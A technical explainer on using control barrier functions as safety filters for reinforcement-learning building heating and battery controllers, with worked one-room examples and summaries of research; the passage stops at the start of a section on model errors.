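# Control barrier functions as safety filters for learned building energy controllers, and how safety violations are measured

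## Learned building controllers and the limits they must respect

A safety filter for a building energy controller is software that checks each command before it reaches the heating, cooling or battery equipment, and changes the command if it would break a limit. Control barrier functions, a tool from control theory, provide one mathematical test for this check. Engineers now train some building controllers with machine learning, and these need a safety filter because a controller that saves energy on average can still let a room get cold or push a battery past its rated charge.

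### What a building controller controls

A heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) system keeps indoor air at an acceptable temperature and freshness by moving heat, air and water around a building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-storey teaching building in Burnaby, Canada, where ten air-handling units supply the rooms. One unit serves six classrooms and an office area. Its fans push the air, three dampers set the mix of fresh and recirculated air, and an electronic valve controls how much hot water runs through the heating coil. A controller can command these devices directly or choose temperature setpoints for simpler control loops to track.

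Engineers divide a building into thermal zones. Heating and cooling needs are much the same throughout a zone, so a single controller can serve it. A zone can be a classroom, a flat, or sometimes a whole small house. Most comfort limits refer to the zone's temperature, which is what occupants feel.

The traditional approach is rule-based control, which uses schedules, setpoints and fixed rules. In a typical example from Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, the controller heats the zones to 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and lets them fall to about 16 °C at night. Such rules are cheap and easy to inspect, but a fixed schedule doesn't adjust for tomorrow's weather or the price of electricity.

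Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the schedule with a plan. At every time step, an optimiser uses a model of the building and forecasts of weather and occupancy to compute the cheapest plan for a period such as the next 24 hours. The controller applies the first step, then computes a new plan.

Reinforcement learning (RL) optimises a controller, called a policy, before it is put into use. A training program lets the policy act on a building or a simulation of one, scores each action with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The finished policy is usually a neural network that turns current measurements into an action.

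RL is attractive mainly because it can learn from interaction and does not require a precise model of the building, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *STEMS*, a study of RL for groups of buildings. A building with many zones and several kinds of plant is laborious to model, and MPC depends on the quality of its model. A trained policy also needs little computation to run. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, timed a policy at 22 microseconds per decision, against about 4 seconds for MPC. Both are fast enough for a controller that acts every 15 minutes, but the policy needs no optimisation software on site.

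The case for RL is weaker than these points suggest. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each policy on 1.2 million 15-minute steps, or about 34 years of heating. That is too long to train in a real building, so they used a simulator, which still required a model of the building. The policies also did not clearly outperform MPC. At the highest discomfort penalty that all three methods shared, energy use differed by at most 2% between MPC and the two RL algorithms, but the RL policies resulted in about twice as much discomfort. However, MPC had better information, including exact forecasts of heat from occupants and appliances.

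### Comfort, equipment and the grid connection

The comfort limit is a band of zone temperature, such as 20 to 24 °C, often wider when the zone is empty. Missing the band by half a degree for an hour does little harm, and the harm ends once the heating brings the zone back into range. Discomfort grows with the size and length of the excursion, so researchers often score it in degrees multiplied by hours. Occupants also react to it. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of ten Montreal homes in which thermostats dropped by 1.1 °C for three or four hours to relieve the grid. Simulated residents, whose behaviour came from real thermostat records, could turn the heating up again. Electricity use in those hours still fell by about 17% on average, but every override reduces the saving.

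Equipment limits protect hardware. A battery has a minimum and maximum state of charge (how full it is, as a share of capacity), a heat pump's compressor has a rated power, and a building's electrical installation has a maximum load. Zhang and colleagues point out that overcharging a battery can cause fire and thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction, and that overloads can damage electrical equipment. A single breach may cause harm that later good operation cannot undo. Some equipment limits need little supervision, since a compressor cannot exceed full power whatever the command. The state of charge is harder to protect because it accumulates the effects of all earlier commands, so a charging rate that is harmless at noon can overfill the battery an hour later.

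The grid connection limits how much power a building, or a group of buildings, may draw. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a summer afternoon on which every building pre-cools its rooms just before electricity prices rise. Each building may be within its own rating while their combined demand overloads the supply. The overload then affects neighbours who had no part in the decision, and a controller that reads only its own building's meter cannot detect it.

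The meaning of a safety claim depends on which limits the filter checks. In *STEMS*, the filter checks the battery, each building's power draw and the total grid load, while indoor temperature appears only in the reward. Any guarantee from that filter therefore covers the hardware and the grid but not indoor temperature.

### A one-room model

A single room is enough to follow how a controller meets or breaks a temperature limit. Treat the room as one store of heat with one leak to the outdoors:

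C × dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + P

Here T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, P the heating power, C the room's heat capacity and R its thermal resistance. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues present this as the simplest room equation suited to control, with added terms for sunshine and for heat from people and appliances. *Trajectory-Independent Flexibility Envelopes of Energy-Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Losses* (Rousseau, Tajoli and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form for a one-zone building.

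Let C be 2 kWh/K, so that 2 kWh of heat warms the room by one kelvin (the same size as one degree Celsius). Let R be 5 K/kW, so that every 5 K of difference between indoors and outdoors drives 1 kW out through the walls. The heater delivers between 0 and 6 kW, the controller sets it every 15 minutes, and the comfort band is 20 to 24 °C. In a quarter of an hour, 1 kW of net heat adds 0.25 kWh and warms the room by 0.25/2 = 0.125 K. Hence:

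next T = T + 0.125 × ((T_out − T) / 5 + P)

Suppose it is 21 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors. Heat leaks out at 21/5 = 4.2 kW. At full power, the room gains a net 6 − 4.2 = 1.8 kW and reaches 21.225 °C after one step. With the heater off, it cools to 21 − 0.125 × 4.2 = 20.475 °C after one step. The leak is then 4.095 kW, and a second step without heat brings the room to 19.963 °C, just below the band. So on a freezing day, half an hour without heat uses up a margin of one degree. At −10 °C outdoors, holding 20 °C takes the heater's full 6 kW, and on colder days no command can keep the room in the band for long.

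The formula treats the leak as constant within each step, which introduces little error: solving the equation exactly for the first step gives 20.48 °C instead of 20.475 °C. The choice of room matters more. The example building of Rousseau and colleagues holds nearly three times as much heat per degree and leaks only 50 W per degree, against 200 W here, so it cools about eleven times more slowly and gives its controller far more time to act than the light, leaky room used here.

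A cap on total energy cannot replace a check on temperature. For the same building, Rousseau and colleagues compared two heating schedules that used the same total energy, one early and one late. Early heating warmed the building sooner, so it lost more heat and ended below the 22 °C minimum. The late schedule stayed within bounds.

### BOPTEST and CityLearn

Tests in real buildings are slow, expensive and hard to repeat under the same weather, so researchers mostly compare controllers in simulation. Even in simulation, the measured saving depends on the baseline. *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies* (Blum, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Pang, Piette and Zhou in which good control rules saved around 65% of energy compared with poor rules, but only 12 to 14% compared with average ones. Shared simulators with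 built-in baselines make it harder to exaggerate savings by choosing a weak baseline.

Blum and colleagues built BOPTEST, a framework of detailed building emulators written in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems by their equations. Each emulator includes the building, its HVAC plant and the ordinary control loops that run it. A controller under test reads measurements and forecasts, and can overwrite high-level setpoints or the signals to individual devices. The built-in controls handle everything else. The user chooses the control interval (U.S. Department of Energy, 2023). Liebeskind and colleagues used the test case of a 192 m² house in Brussels with a 15 kW heat pump and floor heating, where the controller sets how hard the compressor runs every 15 minutes. Other test cases cover much bigger buildings, including a large office added in November 2025, according to IBPSA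 (2025), the international building simulation association behind the project.

CityLearn simulates districts of buildings with batteries, hot and cold water tanks, heat pumps, solar panels and electric cars. It is less detailed than BOPTEST because it treats each building as one thermal zone and predicts its temperature with a neural network. Nweye and colleagues trained that network on runs of EnergyPlus, an established building simulator, in which they deliberately supplied too much or too little heat. At each step the controller sets what share of a storage device's capacity to charge or discharge, and what share of a heat pump's rated power to use. The examples in their paper mostly use hourly steps, but newer versions allow finer ones, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of CityLearn*. Nweye and colleagues recommend CityLearn for quick comparisons between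 algorithms, and more detailed simulators where the absolute energy or cost figures matter.

Some of CityLearn's design choices affect how its safety results can be interpreted. The battery model caps stored energy at the battery's capacity, so a bad command cannot overfill the simulated battery as it might a real one. Outside simulated power cuts, the version that Nweye and colleagues describe has no limit on grid supply, so researchers who want one have to add it. A later beta release includes limits on the electrical connection. The *CityLearn* page of LF Energy, which now hosts the project, describes a backup controller that always keeps occupants comfortable. According to the Intelligent Environments Lab's documentation, however, ideal indoor temperatures belong to older versions, which fixed them in advance. Since version 2.0.0, a controller that sets heating or cooling power can leave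 a building too hot or too cold.

### Why a penalty does not rule out a violation

The common way to train a policy to respect a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an action breaks the limit. A policy that maximises reward will still break the limit whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. In the one-room model, letting the room run one degree cooler cuts the leak by 1/5 = 0.2 kW, which saves 0.2 kWh of heat every hour. If the penalty for an hour spent one degree below the band is smaller than the reward for saving 0.2 kWh of heat, the policy that maximises reward will let the room fall below the band and stay there.

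Liebeskind and colleagues observed this on the BOPTEST house when they varied the weight on discomfort from 0.02 to 2. At the low end, the best response was not to heat at all, and discomfort reached 2,390 Kelvin-hours (degrees outside the band multiplied by hours) per 14-day test. At a weight of 2, the two RL algorithms had 13 and 14 Kelvin-hours. The house's conventional controller had 59 and used more energy, partly because it had no forecast of when the family would be home and the tighter band would begin. Penalties improved comfort but did not eliminate the violations.

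A much larger penalty weight is the obvious remedy, and theory supports it for MPC. Above a certain weight, the penalised problem has the same solution as the strictly constrained one, provided the latter has a solution. RL has no such guarantee. Training maximises an average over many situations, so a rare cold night counts for little, and the network only approximates the best policy. When Liebeskind and colleagues raised the weight to 100, one RL algorithm used 47% more energy than at a weight of 2 and still left 3.8 Kelvin-hours of temperature violations. Two other RL algorithms, which raised the weight automatically during training, left 7.5 and 12.7. The policies did not cause all of these violations. Some tests could begin with the house already outside the temperature band, and the house has no cooling, so even the strictest MPC left 4.3.

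Penalties can also shift a violation from one side of a limit to the other. Nweye and colleagues report a CityLearn experiment in which a policy cooled a house and incurred an extra penalty for making it colder than the setpoint. With the extra penalty at twelve times its base value, electricity use fell by 12%, but total discomfort nearly doubled because the house was too warm. Training adds another hazard because a policy learns partly by trying actions whose results are unknown. Zhang and colleagues note that a penalty may not prevent unsafe actions during training, which matters a great deal if the policy trains on a real battery.

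### What a safety filter does

A safety filter sits between the policy and the equipment and corrects unsafe commands, so the reward can stay unchanged. At each step it uses a model to predict the effect of the proposed action. If every limit holds, it passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest action that meets the limits, if one exists. In the cold room above, at 20.475 °C with a policy that proposes no heating, the smallest correction that keeps the next temperature at 20 °C is about 0.3 kW. A control barrier function also restricts how quickly the room may approach the limit.

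## How a control barrier function corrects a proposed action

A control barrier function expresses a limit as a margin. For the lower comfort limit in the one-room model, the margin is h = T − 20, which is positive above 20 °C, zero at 20 °C and negative below. The states where h ≥ 0 form the safe set. The filter must make this set forward invariant, meaning that a room that starts in the set stays in it. To do so, it caps how fast the margin may shrink, and lowers the cap as the margin gets smaller.

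### The condition in continuous time

Control theorists first used such functions to check finished designs. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, which prove that a system under a given controller never reaches an unsafe state but give no rule for choosing an action. Aaron Ames and co-authors supplied such a rule in 2014 with control barrier functions, which they applied to adaptive cruise control, where a car must keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

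Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, give the standard definition. It applies to a system whose state x changes at a rate that depends linearly on the action u:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) × u

The room model has this form, because the heating power P simply adds to the other heat flows. A smooth function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, at least one action satisfies

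dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = a × h, where a is a positive constant. At the limit, h is zero, so the margin may not shrink. For the room, h = T − 20 is a control barrier function as long as the heater can replace the heat the room loses at 20 °C, which it can do down to −10 °C outdoors.

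The proof of forward invariance is short for this simple choice. If dh/dt + a × h ≥ 0 at all times, then h × e^(at) never decreases, because its rate of change is e^(at) × (dh/dt + a × h). So h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−at), and a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. For the general case, Mestres and colleagues cite a theorem by Ames and co-authors that a controller keeps the safe set forward invariant if it meets the condition and its output does not jump as the state changes.

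This guarantee can fail because building controllers act at intervals rather than continuously. Suppose the room is at 20.5 °C, the outdoor temperature is 0 °C, and a is 5 per hour. The margin is 0.5 K, so it may shrink at up to 2.5 K per hour. With the heater off, the room cools at 2.05 K per hour, so the condition allows the heater to stay off. If the controller then keeps it off for 15 minutes, the room ends the step at 19.99 °C, below the 20 °C limit, even though the action met the condition when it was chosen.

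### The condition in discrete time

Ayush Agrawal and Koushil Sreenath published a version for systems that act in steps in 2017, with a walking robot as their example. It compares the margin at the next step with the margin now. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives it in this form:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − gamma) × h(current state), with 0 < gamma ≤ 1

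The function h is a discrete-time control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies this inequality. The decay rate gamma is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. With gamma = 0.5, a room 0.5 K above its lower temperature limit must still be at least 0.25 K above it one step later.

Forward invariance follows by applying the inequality repeatedly. Write h0 for the margin at the start and h1, h2 and so on for the margins after each step. The condition gives h1 ≥ (1 − gamma) × h0 and h2 ≥ (1 − gamma) × h1. Because 1 − gamma is never negative, these combine into h2 ≥ (1 − gamma)² × h0. After k steps:

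hk ≥ (1 − gamma)^k × h0

If h0 is zero or more, the right-hand side is too, so the state is in the safe set at every step. The proof does not depend on where the actions come from, so the guarantee is the same for a badly trained neural network as for a good one, as long as the filter enforces the inequality on the real next state.

The guarantee covers only the instants at which the controller acts, as Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL*. In the one-room model, this is enough to keep the room inside the band between those instants too. With constant heating and weather, the temperature moves in one direction during a step, so a room that is inside the band at both ends of the step is inside it throughout.

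The inequality also helps when the room is already too cold. If h0 is negative, the bound (1 − gamma)^k × h0 rises towards zero, so the state returns to the safe set over time. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) proves this property along with invariance. At 19.8 °C with 0 °C outdoors, gamma = 0.5 requires 4.76 kW and brings the room to 19.9 °C, while gamma = 1 requires 5.56 kW and brings it to 20 °C in a single step.

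*Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) shows that a discrete-time barrier function exists exactly when the set is forward invariant, so in principle this type of condition does not exclude any safe designs. In practice, the difficulty is finding the function.

Notation varies between papers, so settings are easy to misread when comparing them. Yang and colleagues write ρ for 1 − gamma, so a large ρ means a strict filter. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, reverse the sign of the function, so safe states have values of zero or below. They also stress that the filter needs a model of the system while it runs, because it must predict the next state to apply the test.

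### The quadratic program on the one-room model

To find the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal, the filter solves an optimisation problem at each step. For one heater it is:

minimise (P − P_proposed)² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − gamma) × h(current state)

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. It has a single best answer, which standard software finds reliably. It is a QP only if the next margin depends linearly on the action, as it does for the room.

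Suppose the room is at 20.5 °C, it is 0 °C outdoors and the policy proposes no heating. Heat leaks out at 20.5/5 = 4.1 kW, so without heating the room falls to 20.5 − 0.125 × 4.1 = 19.9875 °C. The current margin is 0.5 K. With gamma = 0.5, the next margin must be at least 0.25 K, so the temperature must be at least 20.25 °C. The proposal falls 0.2625 K short. Each kilowatt adds 0.125 K in a step, so the smallest sufficient correction is 0.2625/0.125 = 2.1 kW. The filter sends 2.1 kW to the heater, and the room ends the step at 20.25 °C.

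Substituting the room equation into the condition gives the general rule:

P ≥ (T − T_out)/5 − 8 × gamma × (T − 20)

The first term is the leak, and the second is how far heating may fall below it. The second term shrinks to zero as the room approaches 20 °C. With one device and one limit, the QP reduces to taking the larger of the proposed heating and the minimum the two terms give.

### What gamma buys and what it costs

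Setting gamma to 1 makes the right-hand side of the condition zero, so the condition requires only that the next state be safe. This is the one-step check described at the end of the previous section. In the worked example, the filter then requires only 0.1 kW, and the room ends at exactly 20.0 °C. If the policy keeps proposing no heat, the filter requires 4 kW at the next step to match the room's heat loss at 20 °C.

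A smaller gamma spreads this correction over time. With gamma = 0.5 and a policy that keeps proposing zero heating, the filter raises the heating to 2.1, 3.05 and 3.5 kW in successive steps as the room settles towards 20 °C. The heating rises gradually instead of jumping, and the room stays away from the limit for longer. This extra margin is temporary, because the room ends up close to 20 °C under any gamma if the policy never proposes heating. A persistent error in the model then takes the room below the limit, and further below it with a small gamma than with a large one.

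A smaller gamma leaves the controller less freedom. At 0 °C outdoors, the filter with gamma = 1 overrides a proposal of no heating only when the room is below about 20.5 °C. With gamma = 0.5 the threshold rises to about 21.05 °C, and with gamma = 0.1 the filter overrides the proposal everywhere in the comfort band. Even at 24 °C, the warmest temperature allowed, the gamma = 0.1 filter raises the heating to 1.6 kW, because the unheated room would lose more than a tenth of its margin in one step.

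That freedom is useful when electricity prices vary. The table starts with a room at 21 °C, an outdoor temperature of 0 °C, and a policy that proposes no heating for an hour.

| gamma | Heat in the first half-hour | Heat in the whole hour | Temperature after the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 kWh | 2.1 kWh | 20.0 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.6 kWh | 2.2 kWh | 20.1 °C |
| 0.1 | 1.7 kWh | 3.5 kWh | 20.7 °C |

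Holding the room at 21 °C would take 2.1 kWh in the first half-hour. If energy is expensive during that half-hour, a policy can avoid nearly all of this heating under the gamma = 1 filter, but less than a fifth of it under gamma = 0.1. Lowering gamma from 1 to 0.5 adds much less cost than lowering it to 0.1, because the total heating over the hour barely changes.

The effect of a given gamma also depends on the length of the time step. A controller that can use up to half the remaining margin every 15 minutes can use up to 94% of the original margin in an hour, so a value from a study with hourly steps cannot be used unchanged in a controller that acts every 15 minutes.

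### Several limits at once

The upper comfort limit has its own barrier, h = 24 − T. The same steps give an upper bound on heating:

P ≤ (T − T_out)/5 + 8 × gamma × (24 − T)

At 20.5 °C and gamma = 0.5, the upper comfort barrier allows 18.1 kW of heating. The heater's maximum is 6 kW, so the barrier has no effect. At 23.8 °C with 0 °C outdoors, it allows 5.56 kW, so the filter reduces a full-power command from 6 kW to 5.56 kW. The two comfort barriers cannot conflict, because heating that exactly offsets the heat loss satisfies both.

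A battery needs a barrier too, because its charge accumulates. Let E be the stored energy in kWh, b the charging power in kW and 9 kWh the upper limit. Ignoring losses, a 15-minute step adds 0.25 × b to E. The barrier h = 9 − E then gives b ≤ 4 × gamma × (9 − E). With 8.5 kWh in the battery, gamma = 1 allows 2 kW of charging and gamma = 0.5 allows 1 kW. A second barrier, h = E − 1, would keep at least 1 kWh in the battery.

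A cap on electrical power limits the current action directly, because power does not accumulate. If the household's other appliances draw 3 kW and the grid connection allows 5 kW, heating and charging together may draw at most 2 kW in this step, whatever happened before. The cap has no margin to use up gradually, so gamma plays no part in it. The heater's range of 0 to 6 kW works the same way. Mestres and colleagues note that such input limits fit into the QP as ordinary linear constraints beside the barrier conditions.

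The constraints interact, so the filter has to solve for all devices together. Suppose an electric heater turns 1 kW of electricity into 1 kW of heat, and the policy proposes no heating and 3 kW of charging. The room is at 20.5 °C, the battery holds 8.5 kWh and gamma is 0.5. Correcting each device separately would give 2.1 kW of heating and 1 kW of charging, which together exceed the 2 kW available. The joint QP keeps the 2.1 kW of heating and discharges the battery at 0.1 kW. When the constraints allow more than one way to share a correction, the engineer can weight the devices in the objective so the filter changes the less important one first.

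When the filter meets every barrier condition at every step, the state stays inside all the safe sets. The filter can do this only if at least one action always meets every constraint, which may not be true when there are several limits. For example, if the other appliances drew 4 kW and the battery were nearly empty, the 2.1 kW of heating would not fit under the cap.

Solving a QP at every step is slow in training, where a simulator may run thousands of environments in parallel. Mestres and colleagues therefore derive an explicit formula for the solution. They divide the states into regions according to which constraints are active, meaning they hold with equality, and within each region the controller calculates the answer directly. It calls the optimiser again only when the state enters another region.

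### Which action the learning algorithm records

An engineer can add a filter to a trained policy or use one while the policy trains. The main benefit of filtering during training is that the policy can try actions on real equipment without breaking the limits, but the filter also changes what the algorithm learns from.

RL algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In the worked example, the policy proposed 0 kW and the heater ran at 2.1 kW, so the record could contain either number. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that the choice depends on the algorithm. An on-policy algorithm, which learns only from actions that the current policy produced, must record the proposed action. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from other controllers' behaviour, so it can record either the proposed action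 or the executed one, as if an expert had chosen the latter.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two designs that follow from this choice. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, so the algorithm evaluates the proposed action and the filter's effect appears only in the results. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, so the algorithm evaluates the executed action and traces its dependence on the proposal through the QP. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable reward. For some algorithms that explore randomly and estimate only the value of states, the training updates are also identical.

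For other algorithms, learning differs between the designs because of a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the cold room, proposals of 0, 1 and 2 kW all become 2.1 kW. They produce the same temperature and reward, so the training data don't show that 2 kW needed a much smaller correction than 0 kW. If the filter is part of the environment, all three proposals have the same estimated value. If it is part of the policy, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action. In both cases, the gradient used to adjust the policy is zero in the direction that would reduce the correction.

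The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the executed action is 2.1 kW and the weight is 1, the penalty is 4.41 points for a proposal of 0 kW and 0.01 for a proposal of 2 kW, so the reward again distinguishes between the two proposals. In principle the penalty does not change the best behaviour, since a policy that proposes 2.1 kW itself gets the same result with no penalty. In practice the weight needs care, because Markgraf and colleagues found that a large weight noticeably worsened results on one of their tasks, balancing a pendulum.

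Their experiments cover four simulated tasks, including an energy management problem where the controller must keep indoor temperature near a setpoint at low electricity cost. With an off-policy algorithm and no penalty, the filter-in-the-environment design clearly did better on the energy task, while several training runs of the filter-in-the-policy design failed to converge. With a suitable penalty, the filter-in-the-policy design matched or beat the other on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train. These results favour starting a building project with the filter in the environment and a correction penalty, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The filter-in-the-policy design is worth trying only if that gives poor results.

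### What filtering costs in performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, contrary to a common objection, a filter need not keep a policy from finding the best behaviour. The theorem assumes a "perfect" filter, which blocks every action that would take the system out of the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained, and changes no other action. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, and runs with the same filter afterwards, performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the limits.

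A perfect filter leaves safe actions alone, so every safe policy earns the same reward in the filtered environment. Any policy becomes safe once its actions are filtered, so the two problems have the same best score. The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in a safe state and that the environment's rules do not change over time. For a building, the state therefore has to include the weather and the time of day.

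In the one-room model, the filter is "perfect" with gamma = 1 on both comfort barriers and outdoor temperatures between −10 and 20 °C, because it changes a command only if the room would otherwise leave the comfort band. With gamma = 0.5, it also changes safe commands. If the room is at 20.5 °C, for example, 1 kW of heating would bring it to a safe 20.11 °C, yet the filter raises the heating to 2.1 kW. The theorem therefore does not cover a filter with gamma below 1.

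In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove a weaker result that does apply. Their filter is built around a backup policy that can always return the system to a known safe region. They show that the best filtered policy is optimal among the policies the filter permits, though it may perform worse than the best safe policy, depending on how much the filter forbids. The same holds for the room, where gamma = 0.5 causes only the small loss shown in the table above and gamma = 0.1 causes a large one.

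Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car with two driving tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action forward and checked that the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. Another filter, which used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered baselines. The car has an advantage over a heated room because it is safe once it stops, whereas a room with its heater off keeps cooling.

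*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to two competing robots whose safety depends on each other's moves. With perfect filters, neither robot can gain by switching to a different safe strategy. Buildings on a shared grid connection also affect each other's safety, but they are not opponents in a game that one must lose, so the result does not transfer directly.

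### Why a policy can depend on its filter

All of these optimality results assume that the filter stays in place after training. Removing it is risky because of aliasing. In the filtered cold room, a policy that always proposes 0 kW gets the same reward as one that proposes exactly what the filter requires, so training without a correction penalty doesn't favor the second policy. Without the filter, the policy that always proposes 0 kW lets the room fall from 20.5 °C to 18.5 °C in an hour and to about 9 °C in eight hours.

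Robot experiments show the same effect. Yang and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated point past obstacles to a goal, and tested each one in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with only the filter reached the goal in 98.8% of layouts with the filter running but in 38.7% without it, which is worse than the 51.4% achieved by a policy that had never trained with a filter. Adding a safety term to the reward, which penalised proposals that broke the barrier condition or needed correction, raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7%.

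Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a similar dependence with a simulated drone that follows a figure-eight path and can score at most 250. Their filter plans ahead with a model instead of using a barrier function. With a correction weight of 1, the drone scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With a weight of 10, it scored 211 either way. But every policy they tested broke some limits once the filter was off.

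Adding a filter only after training causes a different problem, because the policy has never learned to work within the filter's corrections. The drone policies trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 222 alone but 200 with the filter running. Yun and colleagues tested both removing and adding a filter after training, using a simulated drone whose intended loop passed above a 3 m ceiling. When the filter was removed after training, no flight was safe. When it was added only after training, every flight was safe, but the drone followed its path 41 to 45% less accurately than one trained with the filter throughout.

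Yang and colleagues drop the filter on their walking robot because its sensors are noisy and its computing power is limited. A building controller has 15 minutes to solve a small QP, so there is little reason to accept the extra failures that come from running without the filter. The building still needs a fallback for when the filter cannot run, such as after a temperature sensor fails. Given the evidence that policies can come to depend on the filter, the building's conventional thermostat should take over at that point, because the policy alone may never have learned to heat the room.

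## When the guarantee does not hold in a building

The invariance proof works for any policy, but a building can violate the proof's assumptions. The heater may be too weak, the model may be wrong, heat may arrive late, limits may conflict, and sensors may give wrong readings. The one-room model is simple enough to show each failure numerically. Control theory has fixes for most of these failures, though the resulting guarantee often covers less than the original.

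### Too little heating power

At −12 °C outdoors, a room at 20 °C loses 32/5 = 6.4 kW, and the heater supplies at most 6 kW, so no filter can stop the room from cooling. The temperature falls by 0.05 K in the first quarter of an hour and drifts towards 18 °C, where the loss equals 6 kW.

At −12 °C, h = T − 20 is not a control barrier function because no available action meets the condition near the limit. The comfort band describes what occupants want, but a safe set must also be one that the equipment can maintain. Control theorists call such a set control invariant. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) defines it as a set within which some control policy can keep the system for all time.

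A filter that checks only the next step can use up the margin the room needs later. During a four-hour cold spell at −12 °C, with heating at full power, the gap between the room and 18 °C shrinks by 2.5% per step, so 67% of it remains after 16 steps. To end the spell 2 K above 18 °C, the room must start 2/0.667 = 3 K above it, at 21.0 °C.

Suppose the room does start at 21.0 °C, and the policy proposes no heating. With gamma = 0.5, the filter requires 2.6 kW in the first step, then 4.5, 5.45 and 5.93 kW. In the fifth step it requires 6.16 kW, which the heater cannot deliver. By then the room is at 20.06 °C with three hours of cold to come, and even with the heater at full power it falls to 19.5 °C by the end of the cold spell. Full power from the start would have kept the room at 20 °C.

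The true lower limit for this room depends on how much cold weather is still to come. It is 21.0 °C with four hours of the cold spell left and 20.45 °C with two. The limit also rises before the spell begins. If it is 0 °C outdoors beforehand, the heater needs an hour and a quarter at full power to warm the room from 20 to 21 °C, so preheating has to start at least that long before the spell.

A comfort band that tightens in the morning creates the same problem. If the lower limit rises from 17 to 20 °C at 7 am, a room at 17 °C needs 2.75 hours of full-power heating to reach 20 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors, and 4.75 hours at −5 °C. Preheating is not always enough. At −12 °C outdoors, a room that starts at 24 °C, the top of the band, falls below 20 °C within eleven hours, so a longer cold spell requires a bigger heater or a lower limit.

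Calculating the safe set takes a few lines for one room but is much harder for a building with many zones. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the limit for computing such sets in advance at three or four state variables, unless the designer accepts a conservative approximation.

### Predictive safety filters and backup controllers

A predictive safety filter avoids computing the safe set in advance by searching at each step for a plan that would keep the system safe if the policy's proposal went ahead. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), every planned state and action must respect the limits, and the last planned state must lie in a terminal safe set, where a simple known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The first planned action must be as close as possible to the policy's proposal.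 The filter sends that action to the equipment and plans again at the next step.

For the room, the terminal set could be the comfort band once the outdoor temperature is back above −10 °C. The plan must extend past the end of the cold spell, so with the preheating time it must cover at least five and a quarter hours, or 21 steps. Suppose the room is at 21.5 °C when the four-hour spell begins, and the policy proposes no heating. A one-step filter with gamma = 1 accepts this because the room will still be at 20.66 °C a quarter of an hour later. The predictive filter raises the heating to 2.1 kW because a room below 20.92 °C at that point could not stay in the comfort band for the remaining three and three-quarter hours.

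When the filter cannot find a new plan, Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 method shortens the planning horizon by one step. If the model is right, the rest of the previous plan still solves this shorter problem. The filter can keep shortening the horizon until the system reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. Beyond a correct model, this argument requires only that a plan exist at the start.

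A related method replaces the search for a plan with a simulation of a fixed backup controller. He, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints*, give the formula for the resulting barrier:

h(x) = the smaller of (a) the lowest margin during the backup run and (b) the terminal margin at its end

Suppose the room's backup controller heats at full power up to 23 °C. From 21.5 °C at the start of the cold spell, the backup run ends at 20.33 °C, so the margin is 0.33 K, compared with 1.5 K for the plain comfort barrier. The backup controller need never run, because its purpose is to show that a safe option exists. The filter restricts the policy only enough to preserve that option.

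This construction guarantees that the filter's problem is feasible from any state where the backup run stays safe and ends in the terminal set, because the backup controller's own action then meets every limit. But a poor backup makes the safe set small, as Yun and colleagues stress. If the room's backup heated at only 5 kW, the room would have to start the cold spell at 23.5 °C instead of 21.0 °C, and the filter would override many harmless commands.

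Both methods depend on the weather forecast, so the guarantee fails when a spell forecast to last four hours lasts six. A wrong forecast is a form of model error.

### Errors in the model

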